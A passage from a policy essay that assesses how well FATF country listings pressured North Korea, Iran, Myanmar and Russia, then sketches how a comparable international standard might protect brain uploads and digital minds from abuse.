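Listing puts pressure on a government mainly through banks. It does little if the country has hardly any foreign bank accounts to lose, as in North Korea, or if the government would lose more than it gained by complying, as in Iran. It also does little in Myanmar, where the government does not fully control the people committing the crimes. The pressure never starts unless the FATF's members agree to list the country.

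### North Korea

The FATF has called for countermeasures against North Korea since 2011. It asks every country to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close those banks' branches and limit business with North Koreans. United Nations sanctions require much the same. Banks in New York have no North Korean accounts left to close, so the FATF has little more to threaten.

Even so, FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) warned in June that North Korea had become more connected to the international financial system. The country hides behind front companies, shell companies and joint ventures. For example, a trading firm in a Chinese border city could open an account in a local director's name and buy machine parts for an owner in Pyongyang, and the bank would see only a Chinese customer. Such schemes have become harder to trace since Russia vetoed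 the renewal of the mandate of the UN panel of experts that investigated sanctions breaches, in March 2024.

North Korea also steals so much that it depends less on ordinary banking. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange for virtual assets, which are digital tokens, such as Bitcoin, that people can hold and send without a bank. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI linked the theft to the group that took $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

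Other companies froze about $3 billion of the Binance money. But Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Cyber Heist*, citing the analytics firm TRM Labs, that the hackers had already moved $2.4 billion to where no issuer could freeze it. South Korea's central bank estimates North Korea's annual output at around $30 billion, so $2.4 billion is about 8% of it. The hackers will lose some of the money to brokers and may lose more to investigators. However much they keep, North Korea receives very little lawful foreign money that a listing could reduce.

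Morse's theory of market enforcement requires a country to compete for foreign money. North Korea does not, so it has nothing left to lose from being listed. The listing may still help to contain the country by making banks elsewhere more careful, but it gives the government almost no reason to reform.

### How virtual assets get round banks

Someone with stolen virtual assets can avoid banks, including the correspondent banks that could stop a dollar payment, until he wants ordinary money. The laundering might go like this:

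1. The hackers send the tokens to wallets they control. A wallet works like an account on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, and anyone can create one without showing identification.
2. They swap tokens that a company can freeze for tokens that nobody can. Tether and Circle, which issue stablecoins, can block their own coins at any address. No company has that power over Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and the FBI saw the Binance hackers convert most of their haul into Ethereum.
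3. They split the money among many wallets and pass it through exchange services that run on software, with no staff to ask questions.
4. A broker buys the tokens for cash, or pays for them through a bank account in someone else's name.

Only the fourth step might involve a bank. That bank could be in a country on neither list, and its customer may have no visible connection to North Korea.

Investigators have some advantages too. Because the blockchain is public, the FBI could publish 628 addresses linked to the theft and ask exchanges to block them. An issuer can also freeze tokens within minutes, while a court order against a foreign bank account can take months. So some of the power to stop payments has moved from banks to the companies that issue and exchange tokens. That power is useful only if those companies cooperate or their governments make them.

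The FATF's standards require countries to license or register crypto companies and supervise them. By April 2026, only 51 of the 149 jurisdictions assessed (34%) were largely compliant, up from 29% a year earlier, according to CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026). Some criminal networks had also begun to issue their own stablecoins, which are harder for the authorities to freeze.

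In October 2026 the plenary agreed to a targeted review of countries with large virtual-asset sectors and to faster follow-up on the gaps it finds. The FATF will publish results in June and October 2027, according to The Tribune. Choosing countries this way is an improvement because the FATF's usual filter could miss a small country that hosts an enormous exchange, much as it would have missed Nauru's shell banks. The targeted review should include such a country.

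The FATF has promised training and other support for the countries concerned. It has not announced a new penalty for those that do badly, though it could still put them on its ordinary lists. Even a successful review would only make it harder for North Korea to spend what it steals, and the hackers would probably look for a broker in a country with weaker rules.

### Iran

Iran had much more to lose than North Korea. It exports oil, imports machinery and has a large banking sector that seeks foreign accounts. In June 2016, the year after it signed a nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, Iran committed to a FATF action plan, and the FATF suspended its countermeasures in response.

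Iran's action plan expired in January 2018 with most of it unfinished. In October 2019 the FATF asked states for limited measures, such as closer supervision of Iranian banks' foreign branches, and in February 2020 it called for full countermeasures again.

Much of the dispute concerns two UN treaties, one against organised crime and one against terrorist financing. Iran's parliament approved both in 2018, but the senior bodies that review its legislation held them up until 2025. In January 2026 Iran told the FATF that it had ratified them. The FATF replied that the conditions Iran had attached to the treaties, known as reservations, were too broad.

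The FATF also objects to an exemption in Iranian law for groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism", which allows a defence that the FATF's standards do not. If a businessman in Tehran were charged with financing terrorism for sending money to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, he could argue that the law does not apply because Hezbollah is resisting an occupation.

This is a question of foreign policy for Iran, because the state itself supports Hezbollah and Hamas. If Iran removed the exemption and enforced the law, its prosecutors would have to investigate its own officials. Pakistan had a milder version of the same problem with its militants, but it urgently needed an IMF loan and could expect foreign banks to be more willing to deal with it afterwards.

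Iran could expect much less from leaving the FATF's list. The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. A bank in Frankfurt that risked a large American fine for handling an Iranian payment would still refuse the payment if Iran were delisted. Iranian opponents of the treaties also warned that greater transparency would expose how the country gets round sanctions.

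The pressure has had some effect. Iranian supporters of the treaties argued that even banks in friendly countries such as China were using the blacklist as a reason to turn Iranians away, and they eventually won approval for the treaties. In September 2026 Iran reported further progress, including a system for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets, according to *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. The FATF called this progress limited and told Iran to change its primary legislation so that no exceptions remain. Iran has been willing to make the easier changes, but nobody has offered it enough to make removing the exceptions worthwhile.

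### Myanmar's three listings

Myanmar is a closer parallel to a country that hosts abuse of uploads, because criminals there imprison and torture people as part of a business. It also has one of the longest records on the FATF's lists.

The FATF first blacklisted Myanmar in 2001 and removed it in October 2006. It relisted the country in February 2010, on the first of the current lists, and FATF's *Myanmar* records a long series of statements until the country left again in June 2016. A regional evaluation in 2018 was unfavourable, and the FATF grey-listed Myanmar in February 2020. Myanmar has spent about 18 of the past 25 years on one of the lists. The reforms that got it removed in 2006 and 2016 either did not last or did not cover enough.

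Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and a civil war spread across much of the country. Its FATF action plan expired that September. In October 2022, with most of the plan's items still unaddressed, the FATF moved Myanmar to the black list. It asked other states to apply enhanced due diligence but not countermeasures.

### The compounds and who controls them

A scam compound is a guarded complex where workers defraud people online. A typical worker might answer an advertisement for a customer-service job in Bangkok. A driver takes him across the border into Myanmar, where guards seize his passport and tell him he owes several thousand dollars for the journey. He must then message strangers all day, posing as a romantic partner or a successful investor, until they put their savings into a fake trading site. If he misses his quota, the guards may beat him.

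An estimated 120,000 people in Myanmar have been forced into this work, according to The Tribune's *New landmark report from FATF calls for global action*. Investigators have identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the compounds across Southeast Asia. Some suffer sexual exploitation and torture as well as violence and debt bondage.

Many of the compounds are near Myawaddy, on the Thai border, in an enclave run by an ethnic Karen warlord, according to Asia Financial's *Shell Companies Are 'Getaway Cars,' Dirty Money Watchdog Says*. The warlord, Saw Chit Thu, leads a militia that spent years as a border force under the army's nominal command. Criminal groups, often led by Chinese nationals, run the scams. The militia provides land and protection and takes a share of the money.

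The army needs militias like this one to hold territory against rebels. If it closed the compounds, it would cut off an ally's income and might turn him into an enemy. In other places the government has no authority at all. In August 2024 the finance minister of the rival National Unity Government claimed that resistance forces controlled 70% of the country, including areas they held only partly, according to The Japan News' *Myanmar Resistance Official Asks Japan to Put Pressure on Junta* (2024). He had reason to exaggerate, but even if the true figure was much lower, the FATF was asking the government to police places its officers could not enter.

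The biggest releases of workers came after neighbouring countries acted. In late 2023 China lost patience with compounds in Laukkai, a town on its border. A rebel alliance captured the town soon afterwards, and tens of thousands of scam suspects ended up in Chinese custody. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to parts of the border, including Myawaddy, and militias there released about 7,000 people. Many compounds kept running on generators and satellite internet. But China and Thailand had put pressure directly on the people who controlled the buildings, without relying on Myanmar's government to do it.

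### Whether the listing reached the operators

Suppose a retired teacher in Ohio loses $50,000 to a scam compound near Myawaddy, Myanmar. She buys stablecoins from an American exchange and sends them to what she believes is an investment account. The operators move the coins through several wallets and sell some for Thai baht at an exchange desk inside the compound, a service the FATF has found in some cases. They use the baht to pay the guards and the militia.

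No bank in Myanmar has handled any of this money. If the teacher's bank applies extra checks to payments to Myanmar, they won't catch anything, because she never sent money there. But a garment factory in Yangon needs a local bank to receive money from its German customers, and it will face those checks every time. The listing probably slows the factory more than the compound.

Scammers also use ordinary bank accounts, often in the names of people they have paid or tricked. Many of these accounts are in the victim's own country or in places such as Thailand, which is on neither list. According to The Tribune, FATF President Giles Thomson told reporters that money in Thailand can move from a victim's account out of the financial system in three to five minutes, while victims take an average of 20 hours to realise what has happened.

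No one appears to have measured how much the listing reduced the compounds' income. Much of the industry's growth came after Myanmar joined the grey list in 2020, so the listing did not prevent it. The compounds might have grown even faster without the listing, but the route the money takes makes a large effect unlikely.

The FATF's demands on Myanmar were also mostly about controls on money laundering. Its 2020 action plan for the country covers the usual subjects, such as financial intelligence, prosecutions and confiscation. Its February 2026 statement on Myanmar did not mention scams. In June it called on Myanmar to deal with the money from scams and to have "due regard" for trafficking victims, but the two items it listed as unfinished were better analysis by the financial intelligence unit and prosecution of money laundering in line with the country's risks. The prosecutions could include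 people who launder scam proceeds, but neither item requires the government to free any victims.

Cambodia got off the FATF's grey list while its scam compounds stayed open. The FATF listed it in 2019 and removed it in February 2023. Asia Financial cites analysts who say that corrupt officials staged "fake crackdowns" in late 2022 to keep Cambodia off the list, but it was already listed, so any such crackdowns were presumably meant to get it removed. By 2025 there were compounds in almost every province, and The Diplomat's *FATF is Behind the Curve on Cambodia's Cyber-scam Compounds* (2025) complained that the FATF had yet to publicly grasp the danger.

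### The FATF's report on the compounds

In November 2026 the FATF published *Combating End-to-End Illicit Financial Flows Linked to Scam Compounds*, which draws on more than 100 case studies. In one, investigators used blockchain records to trace over $100 million from victims to a group of wallets belonging to a single compound, and then towards the points where launderers exchanged it for ordinary money. A compound's finances can therefore be quite visible even when the host government does nothing.

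The report found that police action had led operators to spread out into smaller, more mobile sites, including rented flats, coffee shops and moving vehicles. It found scam compounds or related activity in Africa, Europe and the Americas as well as Asia. A list of countries is a poor tool against a business that can easily move from one country to another.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds* summarises six principles from the report. The FATF wants governments to focus less on buildings and more on leaders, recruiters and traffickers. It also wants them to disrupt the services that scammers depend on, share information with technology companies, and freeze money within the first 24 to 72 hours. Finally, it asks them to put victims at the centre of investigations and to keep changing their methods as the scammers do.

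None of the six is about listing countries. This may change, because the FATF plans a wider study of how to use its powers against fraud. But the FATF has no investigative function and cannot seize money itself, so everything in the report depends on national police forces and private companies, and the governments best placed to raid the compounds are the least likely to follow its advice.

### A deadline that keeps moving

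The FATF has repeatedly threatened Myanmar with countermeasures and then postponed the deadline. In October 2025 it gave the country until February 2026 to make further progress (Hong Kong Security Bureau notice, 2025). In February it extended the deadline to June, and in June to October. At the October plenary it extended the deadline to February 2027, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

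The FATF had threatened countermeasures only if Myanmar made no further progress, and in June it found some. Myanmar's police were using more financial intelligence, investigating more cases with foreign help and confiscating more criminal property. A government can keep putting off countermeasures by completing one or two items every few months.

Some governments want the pressure to end. On the last day of the October plenary, Reuters reported in *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026) that Japan was lobbying to remove Myanmar, citing a senior Japanese official and another person familiar with the matter, who said at least one other major Asian country was doing the same. Many Japanese companies stayed in Myanmar after the coup, and the official said removal would make business easier and help the economy recover. Two years earlier, the National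 Unity Government's finance minister had asked Japan to press the FATF for tougher measures.

In Morse's theory, businesses that suffer from a listing lobby the listed government to reform. In this case, Japan, which has businesses in Myanmar, lobbied the FATF to remove Myanmar from the list. Japan failed in October, when the FATF kept Myanmar on the list and strengthened its language about scams. But Japan is a member of the FATF, which works by consensus, so Japan's opposition could make countermeasures difficult to adopt in February.

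Countermeasures might not affect the compounds. They would close more bank channels, which the operators largely avoid, and hurt exporters and families who rely on money from abroad. India's central bank has reminded firms that the FATF's warnings do not forbid legitimate trade with listed countries, according to Business Standard's *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list* (2026). If neighbours apply new measures that lightly, Myanmar's government may decide it can tolerate them.

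### Russia, suspended but not listed

In October 2022, at the meeting where it blacklisted Myanmar, the FATF further restricted Russia's role in the organisation because of the invasion of Ukraine (India Today's *Myanmar placed in 'blacklist', Russia sidelined by money-laundering watchdog FATF*). It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 and confirmed the suspension in October 2026. Russia cannot attend meetings or vote, but it is on neither list, so banks have no FATF listing to take into account.

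There is a respectable argument for not listing Russia. The lists are supposed to reflect a country's controls on illicit money, and the criteria do not include invading a neighbour. Russia's results in its 2019 evaluation were not nearly poor enough for referral. If the FATF listed countries for their wars, governments could reasonably dismiss its other decisions as political.

Ukraine argues that Russia has become a financial risk in its own right since its good evaluation in 2019, through its dealings with North Korea and Iran and its evasion of sanctions. Any member could nominate Russia for review on those grounds, so the 2019 evaluation need not prevent a listing.

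But listing Russia would need consensus, and China and India are both members with close ties to Moscow. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that Russia had warned India of consequences for defence and energy projects if it did not help block the listing. The FATF has instead urged countries to watch for attempts to get round existing measures (FIAU, *FATF Public Statements*, 2026). Whatever the merits of Ukraine's case, a country with enough powerful friends can avoid the lists, as Nauru could not.

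### The European Commission's list of 2019

The European Commission found out how hard it is to list powerful countries when it tried to go further than the FATF. On 13 February 2019 it adopted a list of 23 countries and territories with weak controls. The FATF had already listed 12 of them, and the Commission added the other 11, including Saudi Arabia, Puerto Rico, Guam and two other American territories.

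The US Treasury rejected the list within hours and said it did not expect American banks to take it into account. Saudi Arabia lobbied European governments, several of which had large trade and defence interests there. On 7 March the EU's member states unanimously blocked the list. They said that the Commission had not used a transparent process or given the listed countries a proper chance to respond.

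That complaint was partly justified, because the FATF spends years arguing with a government before listing it, and the Commission's procedure was much quicker. But the same member states had accepted earlier lists that stayed close to the FATF's, and it is hard to believe they would have united so quickly to defend Samoa or Botswana, which were also on the list. In 2020 the Commission published a new list under a revised method, leaving out Saudi Arabia and the American territories.

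In 2026 the Commission departed from the FATF again, this time to add Russia. FIAU's *EU Commission Delegated Acts on High-Risk Third Countries* (2026) explains that the Commission created a new category because Russia was on neither FATF list. The member states did not block this listing. The EU had already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, so the member states had much less trade left to protect.

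## What states would be judged on if the subject were uploads

Assessors could not grade countries on their treatment of uploads until governments had agreed on what a country should do. Such a standard could follow the structure of the FATF's 40 Recommendations, which cover crimes, duties on private firms, powers for the authorities, and help for other countries. Writers on digital minds have proposed some of the content. The rest of the content is guesswork, and the example figures are invented.

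### Three crimes

Each country would have to make it a crime to copy or run an upload without consent, or to torture one. The nearest FATF requirement is Recommendation 3, under which countries must make money laundering a crime.

Copying an upload and running it need to be separate offences because someone may agree to one and not the other. A woman might have her brain scanned and stored on condition that nobody runs the upload until she dies. If the storage company runs it for a weekend to test it, the company has made no new copy of the file, but it has woken a mind with her memories years earlier than she agreed to. The copying offence would also need an exception for routine backups, or every host that keeps them would be breaking the law.

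Consent should not be a defence to torture. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent can be engineered, and a host who can edit an upload could make it agree to anything. One safeguard they suggest is letting an earlier saved version of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. The standard could require this safeguard for every edit.

The law would also have to count time as the upload experiences it. The UN's minimum rules for human prisoners forbid more than 15 consecutive days of solitary confinement. An upload running at ten times normal speed would reach that limit in 36 hours. A host who left it alone in an empty simulation from Friday evening to Monday morning would have isolated it for about 25 days.

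Recommendation 3 is an imperfect model because it built on existing crimes. Countries had long punished drug dealing and fraud, so they only had to outlaw laundering the proceeds. Abusing an upload is not yet a crime, and to make it one, a parliament would first have to decide whether an upload is a person or property. If it is property, its owner could treat it however they liked.

### Duties on hosts

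Hosts of uploads would need a licence, just as Recommendations 14 and 15 require money-transfer firms and crypto companies to be licensed or registered. The FATF also expects countries to look for firms that operate without a licence or registration. Police can find an illegal money-transfer business by posing as customers, but that method wouldn't find a private individual who keeps an upload at home and has no customers.

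A host would also have to keep a consent record for each upload, much as Recommendation 10 requires banks to identify their customers. The record would cover who the original person was, how many copies may run, at what speed and for how long, and which edits that person allowed. A host could forge this record, so an independent registry should receive it before the scan.

If a person withdraws his consent three years after his upload started running, the upload may want to carry on living. Banking has no equivalent problem, because a customer who closes an account harms nobody. A sensible rule might require the original person's consent to create an upload and the upload's own consent to keep it running.

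Even genuine consent may not prevent exploitation. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if employers wanted unusually compliant workers, one such person could copy himself into an enormous exploited underclass. The standard would therefore need minimum conditions that nobody could waive, such as rest and a way to stop.

The last duty would be to log every running copy, with its speed and any edits. Recommendation 11 similarly requires banks to keep records for at least five years, in enough detail to reconstruct individual payments. But a payment normally leaves a record at two banks, so investigators can compare the two. If a host runs a copy overnight without logging it, the only record may be of slightly higher electricity use.

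### Powers to inspect and rescue

Recommendation 27 gives financial supervisors the power to inspect banks, and Recommendation 31 gives investigators the power to search premises and access computer systems. An upload inspectorate would need both sets of powers, including the power to arrive unannounced.

Bostrom and Shulman liken what is needed to child protection services. This may be a better model than bank supervision, because in many countries a social worker can remove a child from danger before anyone is convicted. The inspectorate would similarly need the power to pause an upload on reasonable suspicion and move it to a safe host.

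The FATF's nearest equivalent to pausing an upload is Recommendation 4, under which the authorities can freeze suspected criminal property before a trial. Pausing an upload resembles freezing an account if the upload experiences nothing while paused, but an upload paused for five years loses that time with its family, while $2 million frozen for five years can be returned intact. If police seize a thousand copies of one programmer, the state has to find somewhere for all of them to live, because deleting the extra copies might be killing people.

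Rescued copies would also raise a political problem. A party boss could secretly make 100,000 copies of a loyal supporter, arrange for the police to "rescue" them, and gain 100,000 votes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of minds created by illegal mass copying, to remove this incentive.

A host might also encrypt the machine and refuse to give up the key, or set it to wipe itself when inspectors arrive. The host may keep another copy of the upload elsewhere, whereas a launderer who destroys his accounts loses access to his money.

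### Help for other states

Recommendations 37 to 40 require countries to share evidence, freeze property at each other's request, and extradite suspects or prosecute them at home. An upload standard could copy most of this, but countries would have to respond much faster. If a country takes two months to answer a request about an upload running at ten times normal speed, the victim experiences a wait of 20 months. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a better model for speed, because its members must keep a contact point open around the clock and be able to order the quick preservation of data.

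Countries also tend to refuse help when the act is not a crime under their own law. A haven that has not passed the three offences could legally refuse most requests, so assessors would have to treat the missing offences as the main failure. Returning a victim is also harder than returning money, because a haven that sends the file back cannot easily prove that no copy remains.

### Grading an invented country

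Imagine a small, prosperous country with three large data centres. It wants foreign business, so its parliament has adopted most of a model law, but its upload inspectorate has four staff. Assessors using the FATF's two sets of grades might produce something like this:

| Part of the standard | Law | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Compliant: all three are in the criminal code | Low: no prosecutions in four years |
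| Duties on hosts | Largely compliant: the licensing law omits private individuals | Moderate: 12 hosts file logs, which nobody checks |
| Inspection and rescue | Partially compliant: inspectors must give 30 days' notice | Low: two inspections and no rescues |
| Help for other states | Compliant | Low: answered 3 of 20 requests, after seven months on average |

This gap between law and results would not be unusual. According to FATF figures reported by CoinGeek, a digital-currency news site, the share of countries with satisfactory technical compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% about a decade later, but effectiveness was only 21%.

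The four years without a prosecution are harder to interpret, because the country may have no abuse or may never have looked for any. The FATF's burden of proof is fair for laundering, because every sizeable economy has some dirty money and a complete absence of cases is suspicious. In the early years of uploading, though, many countries would have no uploads, and it would be unfair to mark them down for rescuing none. Assessors would have to grade them on preparation, perhaps by asking the police to carry out a practice raid.

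### Who would report the abuse

The FATF's system depends on reports from people who are usually not the criminals. For example, a bank that reports a suspicious payment under Recommendation 20 can see the payment and has little to gain from the crime.

An upload's host sees everything that happens to it, but the host is also the likely offender, and the victim may have no connection to the outside world. A murder leaves a body and worried relatives, but a host could torture the thousandth copy of a programmer without anyone else knowing that the copy exists.

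Ziesche (2025), in *Vulnerable digital minds*, proposes two partial answers. One is reporting protocols that let digital minds alert the authorities themselves. Licensed hosts might have to give each upload an alarm that goes directly to the inspectorate. This could help an upload whose lawful employer mistreats it, but a criminal host would leave the alarm out or edit the upload so that it never wanted to use the alarm.

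The other way to detect abuse is to watch for indirect signs that outsiders could notice when they deal with an upload, such as odd behaviour, changes in how it communicates, worse performance or unexplained errors. For example, a software company that rents a programmer's upload might notice that the upload's messages have become short and frightened. But outsiders would see no such signs if a sadist let nobody else talk to his victim, and a host can also edit what an upload says before anyone reads it.

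A third possibility is to put the duty to report on businesses that supply the host. The FATF did something similar when it extended reporting duties beyond banks to lawyers, accountants and estate agents. For uploads, the candidates would include:

- cloud companies that rent out the computers
- clinics that scan brains, which may discover that someone has stolen a file
- payment companies that handle a host's income
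- sellers of large numbers of specialised chips

Cloud companies would probably be the most useful, since their position is much like a bank's. They earn a fee from the host, can see how heavily he uses the machines, and could lose their licences if they ignored warnings. But many customers encrypt their work, usually for good reasons, so the company might see only that someone is using a great many chips, as thousands of firms do when they train AI models. A host who owns his hardware doesn't need a cloud company.

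### What assessors could count

Whatever assessors count, some governments will try to improve the count without improving the treatment of uploads.

| What assessors could count | How a government or host could game it |
|---|---|
| Unannounced inspections, as a share of the country's large computing sites | Inspect the same clean sites repeatedly, or warn the others by telephone |
| Alarms from uploads, and the share investigated within a day | Hosts edit uploads not to complain; inspectors close each case after a quick call |
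| Reports from cloud companies and other suppliers that lead to a case | Suppliers report everyone to protect themselves, and officials open cases that go nowhere |
| Electricity used, compared with the copies in the log | Hosts blame the excess on AI training, or run copies more efficiently than they admit |
| Convictions | Prosecute a few hobbyists and leave the large hosts alone |
| Uploads rescued and still safe a year later | Count one raid on a thousand copies as a thousand rescues |
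| Hours taken to act on foreign requests | Acknowledge every request at once, then do nothing |
| Share of known cases that the country found before foreigners did | Silence whistleblowers, so that foreigners find fewer |

Checking a data centre's electricity use against its log can miss unlogged uploads. Say a data centre uses 10 megawatts and its log lists 1,000 uploads, which the host says need 10 kilowatts each. The figures match, but if better software has cut the true need to 5 kilowatts, the host could be running another 1,000 uploads. An assessor would need to know how efficient the host's software is, and the host has a strong reason to keep that secret.

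When assessors count rescues, they should record the number of hosts as well as the number of uploads. A country that breaks up 40 small hosts, each with one victim, has probably done more police work than a country that raids one host with a thousand copies.

Foreign requests are probably the best thing to count, because the governments that sent them hold some of the evidence. The FATF already asks other countries how well a government has cooperated. If Canada sent a haven 20 urgent requests and can show that police visited a data centre after only one, the haven cannot hide the other 19 by keeping bad statistics. This measure would still miss any victim whom no foreign government knows about.

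Assessors could also test the system by placing an imitation upload with a licensed host, having it raise the alarm, and timing the response. Nobody should volunteer a real upload for this, since the test would expose it to abuse. Bostrom and Shulman allow that some systems, if they are possible, might mimic suffering without being conscious, and such a system could serve as the decoy. Decoys would only test hosts that accept uploads from strangers, so they would miss a private torturer with a stolen file.

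Even good indicators would reveal more about lawful hosts than about secret ones, so a high grade would not show that abuse is rare. Laundering is also hard to measure, but authorities have a better chance of catching it than of catching abuse of uploads, because most launderers eventually want to spend their money openly.

### Agreement before listing

The FATF did not have to persuade governments that drug trafficking was wrong. In 1988, the year before the G7 created the FATF, governments adopted a UN convention that obliged its parties to make laundering drug money a crime. The FATF's first Recommendations, in 1990, urged countries to ratify the convention. The FATF extended its standards from drug money to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996, and FATF (2012) lists later amendments, including one in 2018 that covered virtual assets.

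No treaty on uploads exists, so if a group of rich countries began listing havens, a haven could reply that it had never accepted the rule it was accused of breaking. Bostrom and Shulman prefer multilateral action because strict rules in one conscientious country might only make that country uncompetitive. They think it is too early to call for regulation given current knowledge, but they see value in discussing the ideas early.

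The most obvious existing basis for the standards is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984), which more than 160 countries have joined. According to UNODC (the UN's drugs and crime office), many regard its definition of torture as customary international law, which can bind even countries that have not joined the treaty.

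Several rules in the UN Convention against Torture would suit uploads. A member must prosecute or extradite a suspected torturer found on its territory, even if the crime took place abroad. Someone who tortured uploads in a haven country could therefore face arrest while changing planes in Paris. Members must also give each other all the evidence they have.

But the convention covers severe pain or suffering only when an official inflicts it, instigates it, or consents or acquiesces to it. A security service that interrogates a dissident's upload would fit this definition well, if the upload counts as a person. The definition would not cover a private sadist unless the government was involved. The convention's rules on lesser cruelty have the same limit.

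"Acquiescence" might cover some havens. In 1995 police in Montenegro stood by while a crowd destroyed a Roma settlement, and the committee that monitors the convention later held that the authorities had acquiesced in the cruelty. In a 2008 general comment, it also said that a state can be responsible if it knows or has reason to believe that private people are committing torture and fails to take proper steps against them. On this view, a government that ignored detailed warnings about a torture business in its largest data centre might well be responsible. It would not be responsible for a man with a server in his cellar if it knew nothing about him, which would give havens a reason not to look.

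The other difficulty is whether an upload is a person. The convention does not define the word, and its preamble speaks of the "human family" and the "human person". A haven's lawyers would say that the governments that wrote it in 1984 meant people with bodies. The best reply is that an uploaded woman is still the same woman. Bostrom and Shulman hold that being emulated can amount to survival, much like waking from a coma. This argument is weaker for the five-hundredth copy of someone who is still alive and well, though that copy may need the protection most.

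Enforcement under the convention is also gentle. If the committee receives reliable signs of systematic torture, it can open an inquiry, but the inquiry is confidential and a visit needs the government's agreement. The committee may eventually publish a summary. Countries that join a separate protocol agree in advance to visits to places of detention, but the protocol was written for prisons and police cells and would be hard to apply to a private data centre.

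The convention is therefore a useful starting point, but it is not a sufficient standard on its own. Governments would not need to rewrite it, because it expressly allows other treaties to use wider definitions. A new agreement could borrow its rules on extradition and evidence, drop the requirement of official involvement, and define victims to include uploads. For employers who exploit stolen copies, the UN's 2000 protocol on human trafficking may be a better model, since it was designed for private criminals. Under either model, governments would have to agree on new rules before anyone could fairly list a country for ignoring them.

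### Uploads of known people, or every digital mind

The treaty would also have to define whom it protects. It could cover only uploads of identifiable people, or it could cover every digital mind, including AI systems that weren't copied from a human.

A standard that covers only uploads is much easier to enforce. An investigator can compare a suspicious file with the original scan, and a consent record makes sense because there was a person who could consent. That person, or his family, can complain to the police. Governments could also agree to the standard without settling whether any AI is conscious. They would only have to accept that a close enough copy of a human mind might preserve what makes torture wrong.

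The moral argument favours the wide version. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If that is right, an AI that suffers like a human deserves protection even if it was not copied from one. Ziesche goes further and argues for protecting digital minds, including simple, experimental and outdated ones that face deletion, from discrimination as well as suffering. He admits that ideas based on human vulnerability may not fit minds very different from ours.

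A practical argument also supports the wide version. A host could take a stolen upload, remove its childhood memories, change its name and adjust its personality until nobody could match it to the original. Under a badly drafted narrow treaty, he would be safer from prosecution the more he damaged his victim's identity.

But a wide treaty might never get started. Bostrom and Shulman write that current methods of training AI would be extremely unethical if used on humans, and they do not rule out that some existing systems have a degree of moral status. If assessors accepted that existing systems counted, the first countries to fail might be the United States and China, which have the biggest AI companies. Neither is likely to help create a list that would include it. Some governments are already moving the other way. In 2024, Utah barred its public bodies by law from recognising an AI as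 a legal person.

*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, another essay from Meditations on Digital Minds, instead favours preventing the creation of digital minds until certain conditions hold, which might include international agreements on their treatment or reliable ways to monitor their welfare. Agreement would then come before the potential victims existed. The essay argues that prevention would also be much easier to design than a system of protection. An assessor would only need to check whether anyone was running a digital mind, not how well the host treated it.

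Judging states on whether they ban digital minds would work better for human uploads than for AI. The essay suggests better evidence about which systems are digital minds as one condition for ending the ban, so until then regulators could not reliably recognise what they were forbidding. They could recognise a scan of a human brain, so a ban on running one would be fairly clear, though it would be hard on a dying person who saw uploading as their only chance to survive.

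The most workable treaty would probably start with uploads of real people and include anything derived from a human brain scan, however heavily a host had edited it. That would close the worst loophole without putting every AI company under review. Governments could extend the treaty later, as the FATF did with its standards. Until then, it might leave out most of the digital minds that can suffer, since companies could build far more minds from scratch than there will ever be people scanned.

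## What could be withheld from a country that hosts abuse

Even if governments agreed on how to treat uploads, the rules would deter a country only if it had something to lose by breaking them. Being listed by the FATF puts a country's dealings with foreign banks at risk. A country that hosts uploads depends on computers as well as money, so other governments could also restrict its access to chips, cloud services and network links.

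### What each kind of host needs

A business that sells abuse has different needs from a security service that interrogates dissidents. The table shows what each of the four kinds of host would probably need from abroad. Its entries are assumptions, since no such hosts exist yet.

| Host | Outside money | Chips | Cloud services | Network links | Pressure most likely to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
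| Business selling abuse | Yes, from customers abroad | Yes | Useful, but it could buy its own machines | Yes, for its customers | Payment tracing and arrests of customers |
| Employer of stolen copies | Yes, from buyers of the work | Yes, more for every copy | Useful, especially for growing quickly | Yes, though it could send work out on a drive | Import bans and checks by cloud companies |
| Private individual | No | Yes, to get started | Only if he cannot afford his own machines | Only to get the file | Checks on sales of chips |
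| State security service | No, it has taxes | Yes, unless the country makes its own | No | No | Bans on chip exports |

Private individuals, who look hard to reach, may also be the last kind of host to appear. An upload would take up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, on the rough estimate used earlier. Holding that in memory would take 6,500 to 13,000 AI chips, assuming 200 gigabytes per chip, which is a large data centre. An individual could keep most of the file on cheaper disks, but the upload would then run far more slowly. Until software becomes much more efficient, most hosts would be companies and governments.

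Cutting a country's network links might not stop the abuse, because an upload can run on a machine with no connection. It would also disrupt the country's hospitals and ordinary businesses, while upload hosts could switch to satellite internet, as many of Myanmar's scam compounds did.

### Following the payments

The closest existing practice is tracing payments for online child sexual exploitation. A customer in one country can pay for abuse in another, and the victim seldom has a way to report it. The same would be true of a business that sold the torture of uploads.

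FATF's *Detecting, Disrupting and Investigating Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (2025) covers two crimes. In one, customers normally pay €10 to €200 each time to watch live-streamed abuse. Most of the customers police have detected live in Australia, Europe and North America, and many of the people who arrange the abuse are in Southeast Asia. The other crime is extortion, in which someone obtains a sexual image of a child, usually a teenage boy, and threatens to publish it unless the child pays. The first demand is generally for less than €250.

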